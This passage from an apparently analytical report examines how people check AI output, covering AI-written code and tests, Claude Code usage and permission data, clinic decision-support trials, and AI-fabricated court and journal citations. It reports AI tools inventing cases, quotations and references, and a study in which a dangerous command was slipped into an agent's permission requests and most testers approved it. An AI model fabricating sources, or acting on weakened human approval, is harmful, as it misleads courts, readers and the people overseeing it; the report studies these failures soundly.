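Missing requirements are one such kind of error, and many security flaws are missing requirements. In the study by Bappy and colleagues, for example, an ordinary test of the profile feature would log in as a user, change that user's name and confirm that the new name appears. The insecure code would pass this test. To find the flaw, someone has to think to test whether one user can change another's profile.

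A program can also break a rule of the field it is used in. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs of this kind. One program's insurance calculation always divides by 365 days when the convention is to use the actual number. Another program calls for aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles reach their limits, although reaching either one should be enough. A programmer who doesn't know the rule may write a test that contains the same mistake. AI reviewers caught between 0 and 100 percent of such bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The expert needed to catch these bugs may be an actuary or an aircraft engineer rather than a senior programmer.

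Poor architecture is even harder to test for. Suppose an AI writes a second copy of a routine that already exists in the program. Both copies work and every test passes, but months later someone corrects one copy without knowing about the other. A person who knows the code base well might recognise the duplicate immediately, while an equally skilled newcomer might not.

AI can also write tests, but these may give users false confidence in the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-written tests that run and pass are still worse than human-written ones at detecting faults. A model that misinterprets what a program should do may also write tests that check for the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that a person still has to fix some bugs that depend on a particular field or on the meaning of the code.

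Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully. With AI, they can approve a change that passes the tests without realising that they don't understand it. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be more at risk because people with little skill tend to overestimate it. This expectation is based on general psychology, and the experiments with programmers have not yet confirmed it.

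### How much expert time goes into checking

If experts must review AI-written code, better models save them time only if prompting, reviewing and correcting take less time than writing the code themselves. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two relevant trials. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

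The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Tasks now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for those ten and 4 percent less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include no change.

METR thinks the real improvement was probably larger, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

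The follow-up does not report what share of the time went into review, and a shorter total doesn't show that this share fell. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. By METR's estimates for the returning developers, it would have taken 119 minutes with AI in early 2025 and 82 minutes in the follow-up. If reviewing and correcting the output took 30 minutes both times, its share of the work would have risen from 25 to 37 percent. To keep the share from rising, the developers would have had to cut those 30 minutes to less than 21. The 30 minutes is an assumption, but any review time that stayed the same would take up a larger share of the shorter total.

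In a smaller study, *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own or open-source projects. The developers later undid, redid or discarded about 29 percent of the actions that involved a language model, a higher rate than for their other actions. This is a share of their actions, not of their time, and some of the reversals may have been quick experiments that the developers never expected to keep.

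## Usage records and clinic trials: how users of different skill fare

In experiments, researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can measure how often people accept them. Records of ordinary use rarely contain that information, but they show what people delegate to an AI system in their own work and whether more skilled users get better results.

The largest such record comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands on a user's instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each session, and the researchers saw only totals, not the transcripts.

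### Expertise and success

The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating measured expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which reconciliation rules a script had to enforce and catching the month-end case it got wrong.

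A session counted as a verified success, Anthropic's strictest measure, if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. The rates below compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
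|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the advantage came from basic competence. Intermediate users reached verified success at least 13 percentage points more often than novices, but the three levels from intermediate to expert were within 5 points of each other. This strict measure probably misses much useful work at every level, because someone who only wants an explanation of a program has no test to pass. By the looser measure, novices failed completely in 23 percent of sessions, compared with 8 or 9 percent for the more expert groups.

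Part of the gap may come from the way Anthropic measured it. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and is also more likely to have a passing test in the transcript, which counts as evidence of success. When a session goes badly, Claude may correct the user, who then looks less expert. Because the expertise rating and the outcome both come from the same transcript, the study can't fully separate the effect of expertise from the signs of a session that went well. Precise directions might also reflect experience with the tool, not only knowledge of the subject.

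Novices did especially badly once something had gone wrong. In sessions with error messages, failed tests or a frustrated user, 4 percent of novices and 15 percent of experts still reached verified success. Novices gave up with no code written in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The experts' troubled sessions were also worth about twice as much on average, which suggests their problems were harder. The comparison adjusts for value only in broad bands, so it may understate how much better experts are at recovering.

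Experts also get more output to check. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of text, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. Much of this difference reflects the work experts choose. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale brought 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 percent more actions and 63 percent more text per prompt.

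### Coding credentials

Software engineers did only slightly better with a coding agent than other people did, which suggests that safe or effective use does not depend on being a programmer. Among sessions that added or changed code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. The rates of at least partial success were 89 and 88 percent. All ten of the largest occupational groups were within seven points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it.

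The managers' result may be partly an artefact, because a user's explicit confirmation counts as evidence of success and managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. The model could infer an occupation in only about 70 percent of sessions.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. A lawyer who installs a coding agent is probably more technically confident than most lawyers, and a script that looks for missing clauses in a folder of contracts may be easier to get right than a change to a bank's payment system. The near parity still suggests that people who know what a program should do can often get it built without a programmer's training, but it doesn't mean that a randomly chosen lawyer could do an engineer's job with Claude Code.

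This fits the planted bugs in the insurance and aircraft-maintenance programs, where finding the error took knowledge of the convention more than programming skill. A rule that reserved coding agents for software engineers would exclude an accountant who knows the reconciliation rules and admit an engineer who doesn't. But knowing what the script should calculate doesn't help the accountant judge whether it exposes the company's accounts to anyone who has the web address.

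### Success is not safety

An error that the user misses can look like a success in these records. If a user saves insecure code because it passes the tests, the transcript contains firm evidence of success. A more careful user who notices the flaw and spends an hour arguing with Claude about it leaves evidence of trouble. Anthropic did not observe what happened to the code afterwards.

We therefore can't infer much about the difference in harm from the difference in success rates. Suppose novices and experts each have 100 sessions, with 15 verified successes for the novices and 30 for the experts. If one in five of the novices' successes has a hidden serious flaw and one in ten of the experts' does, each group produces three flawed programs. The experts' programs are half as likely to be flawed, but there are twice as many of them. A novice who gives up with no code written has lost time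 but hasn't put a flawed program into use.

Over the seven months, the work also shifted toward tasks that are harder to check with tests. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14 to 21 percent of sessions, and writing documents and analysing data together grew from about 10 to 20 percent. A report has no test suite, and a mistake in configuring a live system may do damage before anyone reviews it. Fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, which is consistent with fewer obvious errors but could also reflect new kinds of user.

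The average value of a session also rose by 27 percent, based on Anthropic's estimates of what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. These estimates are rough, and a task's price doesn't measure the loss from getting it wrong. But if the loss per error had also risen by 27 percent, a fall of about 21 percent in the error rate would have been enough to offset that rise in the simple model of checking. The records don't include error rates, so we can't tell from them whether the expert's check became more or less valuable.

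### Tool experience and supervision

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. The program then asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns (a turn is the work that follows one prompt), while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

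Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The AI news site The Decoder read the same figures less favourably, writing that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91 percent of turns run without interrupting.

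Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these proportions are the same for new and experienced users, interruptions to add context or correct Claude rose from about 1.6 per 100 turns among new users to 2.9 among experienced ones. But nobody knows how many turns needed a correction. Claude will make more mistakes on harder tasks, so a user who attempts them may interrupt more often yet catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

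The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the tool or had bad experiences with it would probably have stopped long before that, so some of the apparent effect of experience may be a difference between those who stayed and those who left. The default settings at the time also pushed new users towards manual approval until they learned to change them.

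Whether the rise in automatic approval made people less safe depends on how many dangerous requests manual approval was catching, which seems to be few. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

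This is the low-prevalence effect in a new setting, probably made worse by fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. Still, experienced users who switch off approval requests seem to give up a weak check that gets weaker during the long sessions in which agents do the most.

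Users push back more when they have something more substantial to judge, and they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but a plan states what the agent intends to do in terms that someone who knows the subject can assess, while a single command may mean little to them. In the June study, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it, so they mostly apply their domain expertise at the planning stage.

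People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high because the model used to classify the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Some customers may review the finished work instead, and Anthropic would not see those reviews.

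Claude partly compensates by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. A well-timed question could alert users to a problem they would otherwise have to notice themselves. But an agent won't ask about something it has misunderstood without registering any doubt, and those errors most need a skilled checker.

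The clearest sign of a falling workload comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If each intervention took as long as before, employees spent about 39 percent less time intervening per session. But that doesn't include the time they spent reading the results, and most of them presumably know both the tool and the subject far better than an ordinary user.

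Software also suits hands-off supervision because people can test it and compare versions before release. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where verifying the output takes the same expertise as producing it.

### Human involvement at Google DeepMind

Even expert organisations with the newest models involve people in most of their work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that the whole process is not speeding up significantly.

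The 88 percent figure doesn't measure the verification burden, because steering includes telling the AI what to build, which a person would have to do even if the code never contained a mistake. The figure also counts a one-line instruction the same as a day of rewriting. And because the people steering the AI were engineers at a leading AI company, the figure can't show whether someone with less expertise could have done the same.

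People still check AI's work after steering it. Across Google, 75 percent of new code is AI-generated and then reviewed by human developers, up from 25 percent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Even if the total amount of new code hasn't grown, reviewers now see three times as much AI code. They may not review more code overall, though, since engineers at large companies commonly reviewed one another's work before AI wrote any of it.

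Other companies report more independence, but in different units. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete without human help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic says Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development. Shares of tasks, work and code changes can't be ranked against one another. All three companies still describe substantial human involvement and are reporting on their own products.

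### Clinics where AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' work, whereas in most of the medical experiments with wrong advice a doctor had to check the AI. Its tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician records a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for the most serious concerns. The clinician makes the decision whatever the signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

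Clinicians need less skill at finding errors under this arrangement. If AI Consult misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, unless the green light made the clinician less careful. Clinicians still need domain expertise to recognise a false alarm, but a specific warning is easier to judge than a whole set of notes that may contain a mistake.

The benefit was also limited, since about 84 of every 100 diagnostic errors remained. Patients whose clinicians had AI support were not significantly more or less likely to feel better later. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, took part in the study. This is another case of a company helping to evaluate its own product, although outside physicians judged the errors.

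### A chatbot that sees the patient first

A trial in western China tested a more familiar arrangement, in which the AI works first and the doctor then sees its conclusions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and writes the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff or go straight to the specialist. The 111 specialists came from 24 disciplines.

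Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when the patient had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it, a difference of about 76 seconds. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for a control report that gave only the patient's age and sex. After the extra reading time, they still saved more than a minute per patient.

Fifteen seconds is not long to judge a medical history and a diagnosis, so Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were simply copying the chatbot. They tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had seen a PreA report from notes by those who hadn't. It performed close to chance, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment when each was compared separately.

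The doctors nevertheless agreed with PreA most of the time. Its reports matched their notes in 66.7 percent of cases for diagnosis and 70.7 percent for tests, and clearly conflicted with them in only 2.8 to 5.7 percent, depending on the category. In the remaining cases the doctor's note was blank, so agreement was above 90 percent where the two could be compared. PreA may usually have been right, with the doctors reaching the same conclusions themselves, and the classifier's failure supports that reading.

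The comparison of notes is weaker evidence about the cases that matter most, those where PreA is wrong. Suppose PreA's diagnosis was wrong for 5 percent of patients and the doctors copied all of those mistakes. The other 95 percent of notes would look the same, and a comparison of all the notes together could easily miss the difference. In the simulated consultations in Madrid, researchers dealt with this by counting how often doctors made the AI's mistake when its suggestion was hidden. A similar count for PreA would need an independent judgement of which diagnoses were wrong.

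The doctors' answers also suggest that the reports had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 called PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those valued its preliminary diagnoses. The suggestions may have helped them reach the same conclusions sooner, which would explain why consultations became shorter without any detectable change in the notes.

PreA offers better evidence on whether the AI's operator needs to be skilled. The operators were patients or the people caring for them, and only a third had been to college. Help from staff made no significant difference to how long the consultation lasted, how easy patients found it to communicate or how useful specialists found the report. Consultations became shorter at every level of education. In the British experiment with lay users, people often left out symptoms because they had to decide what to mention. PreA asked the questions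 itself, in a conversation of about nine turns and three and a half minutes, and every patient then saw a specialist who could ask again.

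## False citations in courts and journals: who makes them and who finds them

Court decisions and scientific papers contain many errors that users of AI failed to catch. Citations to works that don't exist are the easiest to count, because checking one takes only a lookup and little knowledge of law or science. When a qualified person misses one, the cause is probably not a lack of expertise.

### Mata v. Avianca

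The best-known example began as an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers had to oppose a motion to dismiss, but their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, their brief cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion.

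The lawyers therefore missed the error twice, the second time because they relied on the system that had made it. Charlotin's entry lists seven instances of misrepresented case law in addition to the fabrications, so subtler errors already occurred in 2023, although the invented cases got the attention.

### Are there fewer cases now?

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It excludes accusations that the court never took up. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks.

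Robert also gives the number of cases per quarter, which has fallen throughout 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Earlier reports of steady growth usually quoted the database's running total, which can only go up, but the daily rate has also risen. The database grew from 160 cases at the start of July 2025 to 1,455 on 17 May 2026, gaining about 4.0 a day, and has since gained about 4.6 a day.

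Late discoveries can explain how both trends are possible. The database gained 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If decisions in the second quarter came at an even pace, the quarterly counts include only about 700 decisions from that period. The other 175 or so were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late.

The third-quarter count, now 376, will probably rise for the same reason. If the late finds were spread evenly over all earlier decisions, they raised each period's count by about 12 percent, and a similar rise would bring the third quarter to about 420. If they all came from the first months of 2026, they raised the count for those months by about 34 percent, and a similar rise would bring the third quarter to about 500, more than the first quarter. A modest decline is therefore plausible but not certain. The fourth quarter is on course for only about 200 cases, but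 it isn't over, and Charlotin is least likely to have found the most recent decisions.

The counts also lag behind the use of AI, because a court has to receive a filing, notice the problem and rule on it. That took 12 weeks in the *IBSpot* case in Pennsylvania, and almost ten months from brief to fine in *Leiske v. Kidd* in Delaware. Many of this summer's decisions therefore concern documents written last winter or spring, before the latest models came out. Better tools may still have helped, but so may publicity about sanctions, and judges may have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem.

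### Why small firms dominate

In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used Charlotin's data to examine 114 US false-citation cases involving lawyers. The same download contained 160 US cases involving self-represented litigants. The lawyers came from 129 firms and government offices, 90 percent of which were solo practices (65) or firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (51).

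Small practices dominate the American legal profession, which makes that share less striking. If they also file 90 percent of briefs, they make these errors at the same rate per brief as large firms. If they file 70 percent, their rate is almost four times as high. Pfefferkorn has no count of briefs by firm size, so the ratio is unknown.

If small firms do have a higher rate of false citations, a lack of legal expertise does not obviously explain it, since these were licensed lawyers, though Pfefferkorn did not compare their years in practice. In many cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results.

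Lack of access to legal databases explains some cases, including *Mata*, but probably not most. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and LexisNexis's in three, and a lawyer who pays for Westlaw or LexisNexis can usually open the cited cases there. The eight faulty citations in *IBSpot* came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026). A well-known brand may make lawyers less likely to check the citations.

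Lack of time fits the evidence better. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers struggling with heavy caseloads, unreliable support staff, illness and caring for relatives. Much of this account comes from lawyers who had been caught and had good reason to present themselves as overworked rather than careless. Solo practitioners also have nobody else to read their drafts, and the data can't separate that from a shortage of time.

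Having a second lawyer review a brief helps little if that lawyer has no time to read it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which a brief with invented authorities passed through three lawyers. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors but avoided the $3,000 sanctions that the other two received.

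### Who notices first

Charlotin's database has columns for the court, the party, the tool, the type of error and the penalty, but none for who noticed the error. Pfefferkorn's sample combines errors that opponents reported with errors that courts found themselves. Individual decisions often identify who noticed the error, so a rough count is possible from cases where it is reasonably clear who noticed it first.

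The sources most often describe opposing parties finding the false citations. *Hallucination or Old-Fashioned Error?* (Berman, 2026) describes an Ohio construction dispute in which Quandel challenged a citation in Hunt's filing and argued that it was more than a typing mistake. In a decision from New York Courts, a plaintiff accused the defendant's lawyer of misusing AI and copying much of another lawyer's brief. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which the defendant identified the problems and the plaintiff's lawyers failed to correct all of them.

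By contrast, the court found the errors in the Delaware federal case with three lawyers. In a patent dispute, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Choe-Groves writes that the plaintiff's own lawyer told the court about AI errors in a joint brief. The table lists these alongside *Mata*, *Leiske* and four cases from earlier in the report.

| Who raised the errors first | Cases | Number |
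|---|---|---|
| Opponent | *Mata*, *Fivehouse*, *Leiske*, *Quandel*, the New York case, Barago's example | 6 |
| Court | *IBSpot*, *Lnu*, the Delaware federal case | 3 |
| Opponent and court | *Jakes* | 1 |
| Filer | *Disruptive Resources* | 1 |

These eleven cases make it likely that courts rely heavily on opponents to find false citations, but they can't establish a percentage because they are few and happened to attract attention. Opponents have a motive to look for mistakes and can sometimes recover the cost. In Barago's example, the court made the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms pay for the work of identifying the fabrications. The single case in the last row is weak evidence of how well filers check, because an error that a lawyer catches before filing never reaches a judge.

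*IBSpot* offers rare evidence of how many faulty citations an opponent catches. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania counted eight faulty authorities in the motion, while the other side flagged one quotation. If that quotation was among the court's eight, the opponent caught one in eight, although its lawyers may have noticed more errors than they raised.

### Leiske v. Kidd

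A subtler error can survive even after someone points it out, as one did in a brief filed in Delaware's Court of Chancery in January 2026. The parties were arguing about advancement, which is when a company has to pay someone's legal costs while a case is still going on. Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger signed the brief for the plaintiffs. The firm is one of the most prominent in Delaware, according to Steptoe's *Courts Are Sanctioning Lawyers Who Use AI Carelessly*.

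According to the judge's order of 1 July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January, and five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in it. The next day, the plaintiffs' side admitted using generative AI to revise the text, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. The new version removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions.

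One of these descriptions was of *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries (people such as directors, who must act in a company's interest) almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the companies they serve. Will found that this idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using corporate funds for personal benefit.

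As in *Fivehouse*, a lookup would have found a real decision, and its topic would have looked right because both the decision and the claim concern fiduciaries and their personal finances. A careful layperson who read the opinion could probably have seen that it didn't state the principle, but might have hesitated if a lawyer insisted that it supported the argument by implication. In a letter of 29 January, Rollo's side insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported its arguments. The defendants' lawyers had the training to contradict this and a reason to spend time on it.

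Rollo had both kinds of expertise. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, led its internal AI training and was running a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, which he used on this brief. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations. Rollo then filed the brief without verifying the authorities or rechecking the citations himself. Will imposed a $2,500 fine in the final opinion, dated 13 November 2026 in Delaware Courts' *All Courts Opinions and Orders*.

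The firm had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Will treated these safeguards as grounds for not sanctioning the firm. But the safeguards had not stopped the errors, which an opponent with no access to the firm's drafts found within days. The plaintiffs won the underlying dispute despite the false citations.

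Other lawyers have also failed to fix their errors after a warning. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that had more of them. The low-prevalence effect can't explain a second failure, because the person correcting the error already knows that the draft is unreliable. Patching the passages that someone has complained about is quicker than reading every case.

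### Invented references in science

Researchers can audit scientific papers more systematically than court filings, because papers list their references in a structured form, and large databases index most of the works cited. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers shared before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles.

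Zhao and colleagues searched for every cited title in two large indexes, then looked in Google Scholar for those they hadn't found. Some real references always fail to match, for example because of formatting problems. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as a baseline and counted only the later excess as hallucinated citations. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 percent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

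A simple count of missing references can give a badly wrong baseline for fabrication. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 percent of citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. Most of these were errors made by the software that extracted the citations. A second audit, using the papers' source files, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

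*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes another audit, in which Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated citations in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger increase. Their share of papers with at least one such reference grew by 2 percentage points or more in every collection, which is roughly ten times the 2025 share that Topaz and colleagues found. Part of the gap may arise because Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number (standard identifiers for papers), which an invented reference may lack.

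Most of the growth came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references failed to match, so a false reference would usually appear among many sound ones. Hallucinated references that named real researchers tended to name unusually productive and widely cited ones. A familiar name may make readers less suspicious, as Judge Behm warned about familiar case names.

### Junior authors and small teams

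Less experienced researchers let through more of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared the last authors on affected papers, who in many fields are the senior members of the team, with those on similar papers from the same field and time. Before 2023, those on affected papers had published 62 percent fewer papers in arXiv, 73 percent fewer in SSRN and 27 percent fewer in PubMed Central. Hallucination rates also fell sharply with team size.

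Expertise may explain part of this, because someone who knows the literature is more likely to question a paper they have never heard of. But junior researchers may also use AI more, and affected authors' output grew much faster than the comparison group's. Someone writing more papers has less time to check each reference list. Small teams also have fewer people to check it, just as a solo lawyer has no colleague to read a brief. If each author independently had a 30 percent chance of spotting a false reference, a single author would miss it 70 percent of the time and a team of four would miss it 24 percent. In practice, co-authors often assume that someone else has checked, so the benefit of a larger team is probably smaller.

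Knowing how language models work does not prevent the error either. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one hallucinated reference, even though researchers in this field are among the people best placed to know that language models invent references. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

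### Moderators and journals

ArXiv's moderators, who screen papers with help from software, stop only a minority of hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that, by August 2025, their hallucination rate was 4.5 times that of accepted ones. The team estimates that 78.8 percent of non-existent references still get through, because far more manuscripts are accepted than rejected. The moderators don't set out to audit reference lists, so most of the false references they stop are probably in papers rejected for other flaws.

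Journals do no better at catching false references. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still there. Peer reviewers are experts in the subject, but they usually focus on the argument and may never look up a reference that supports a plausible sentence. Rates were higher in the least influential journals and lower in the most influential, with no consistent pattern in between.

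Published false references can also make looking up a citation less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that lead to no real publication. A person who searches for a false reference may therefore find what looks like confirmation. The audit may have missed the most widely repeated false references for the same reason, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

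### Errors that nobody recorded

The scientific audits examined papers whether or not anyone had complained about them. Charlotin's database can't do this, because a case enters it only after someone notices an error and a court writes about it. The number of recorded cases is

AI-assisted filings × share with an error × share of those caught × share of those a court writes about

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". This may well be right for invented citations, but a falling count doesn't show that fewer errors go uncaught. In the example below, which uses made-up figures, readers catch 80 percent of filings with an invented case and 10 percent of those that misstate a real one. In this example, courts write about every error caught, and no filing has both kinds.

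| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Filings with an invented case | 400 | 300 |
| Filings that misstate a real case | 400 | 900 |
| Recorded cases | 360 | 330 |
| Filings whose error nobody catches | 440 | 870 |

The recorded cases fall by 8 percent while the uncaught ones almost double. Recorded cases may also rise in a year when lawyers make fewer mistakes, if opponents begin to run every brief through citation-checking software.

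Comparisons between lawyers and laypeople have the same weakness. Self-represented litigants outnumbered lawyers by 160 to 114 in Pfefferkorn's US data, but nobody has counted how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. Self-represented litigants also often face a lawyer with a good database, which makes their invented cases more likely to be discovered. The ratio therefore can't show how much legal training reduces the chance of filing a false citation.

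AI use by lawyers has probably grown while the quarterly counts have fallen. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If AI use in court filings grew similarly, recorded cases per AI-assisted filing would have fallen faster than the raw count. But summer associates are mostly students and are not typical of the people who file documents in court.

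A study that Brinsa describes could help supply the missing denominator. Stanford researchers collected 127,518 civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, filed between 2020 and 2026 in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. They used documented hallucination cases to calibrate their analysis. Software that recognises AI-assisted writing could give a rough count of AI-assisted complaints, but it could not be used to check whether the law in them was right. To find out how often filings misstate real cases, someone would have to read the opinions cited in a random sample of briefs, including briefs that no opponent or judge had questioned.

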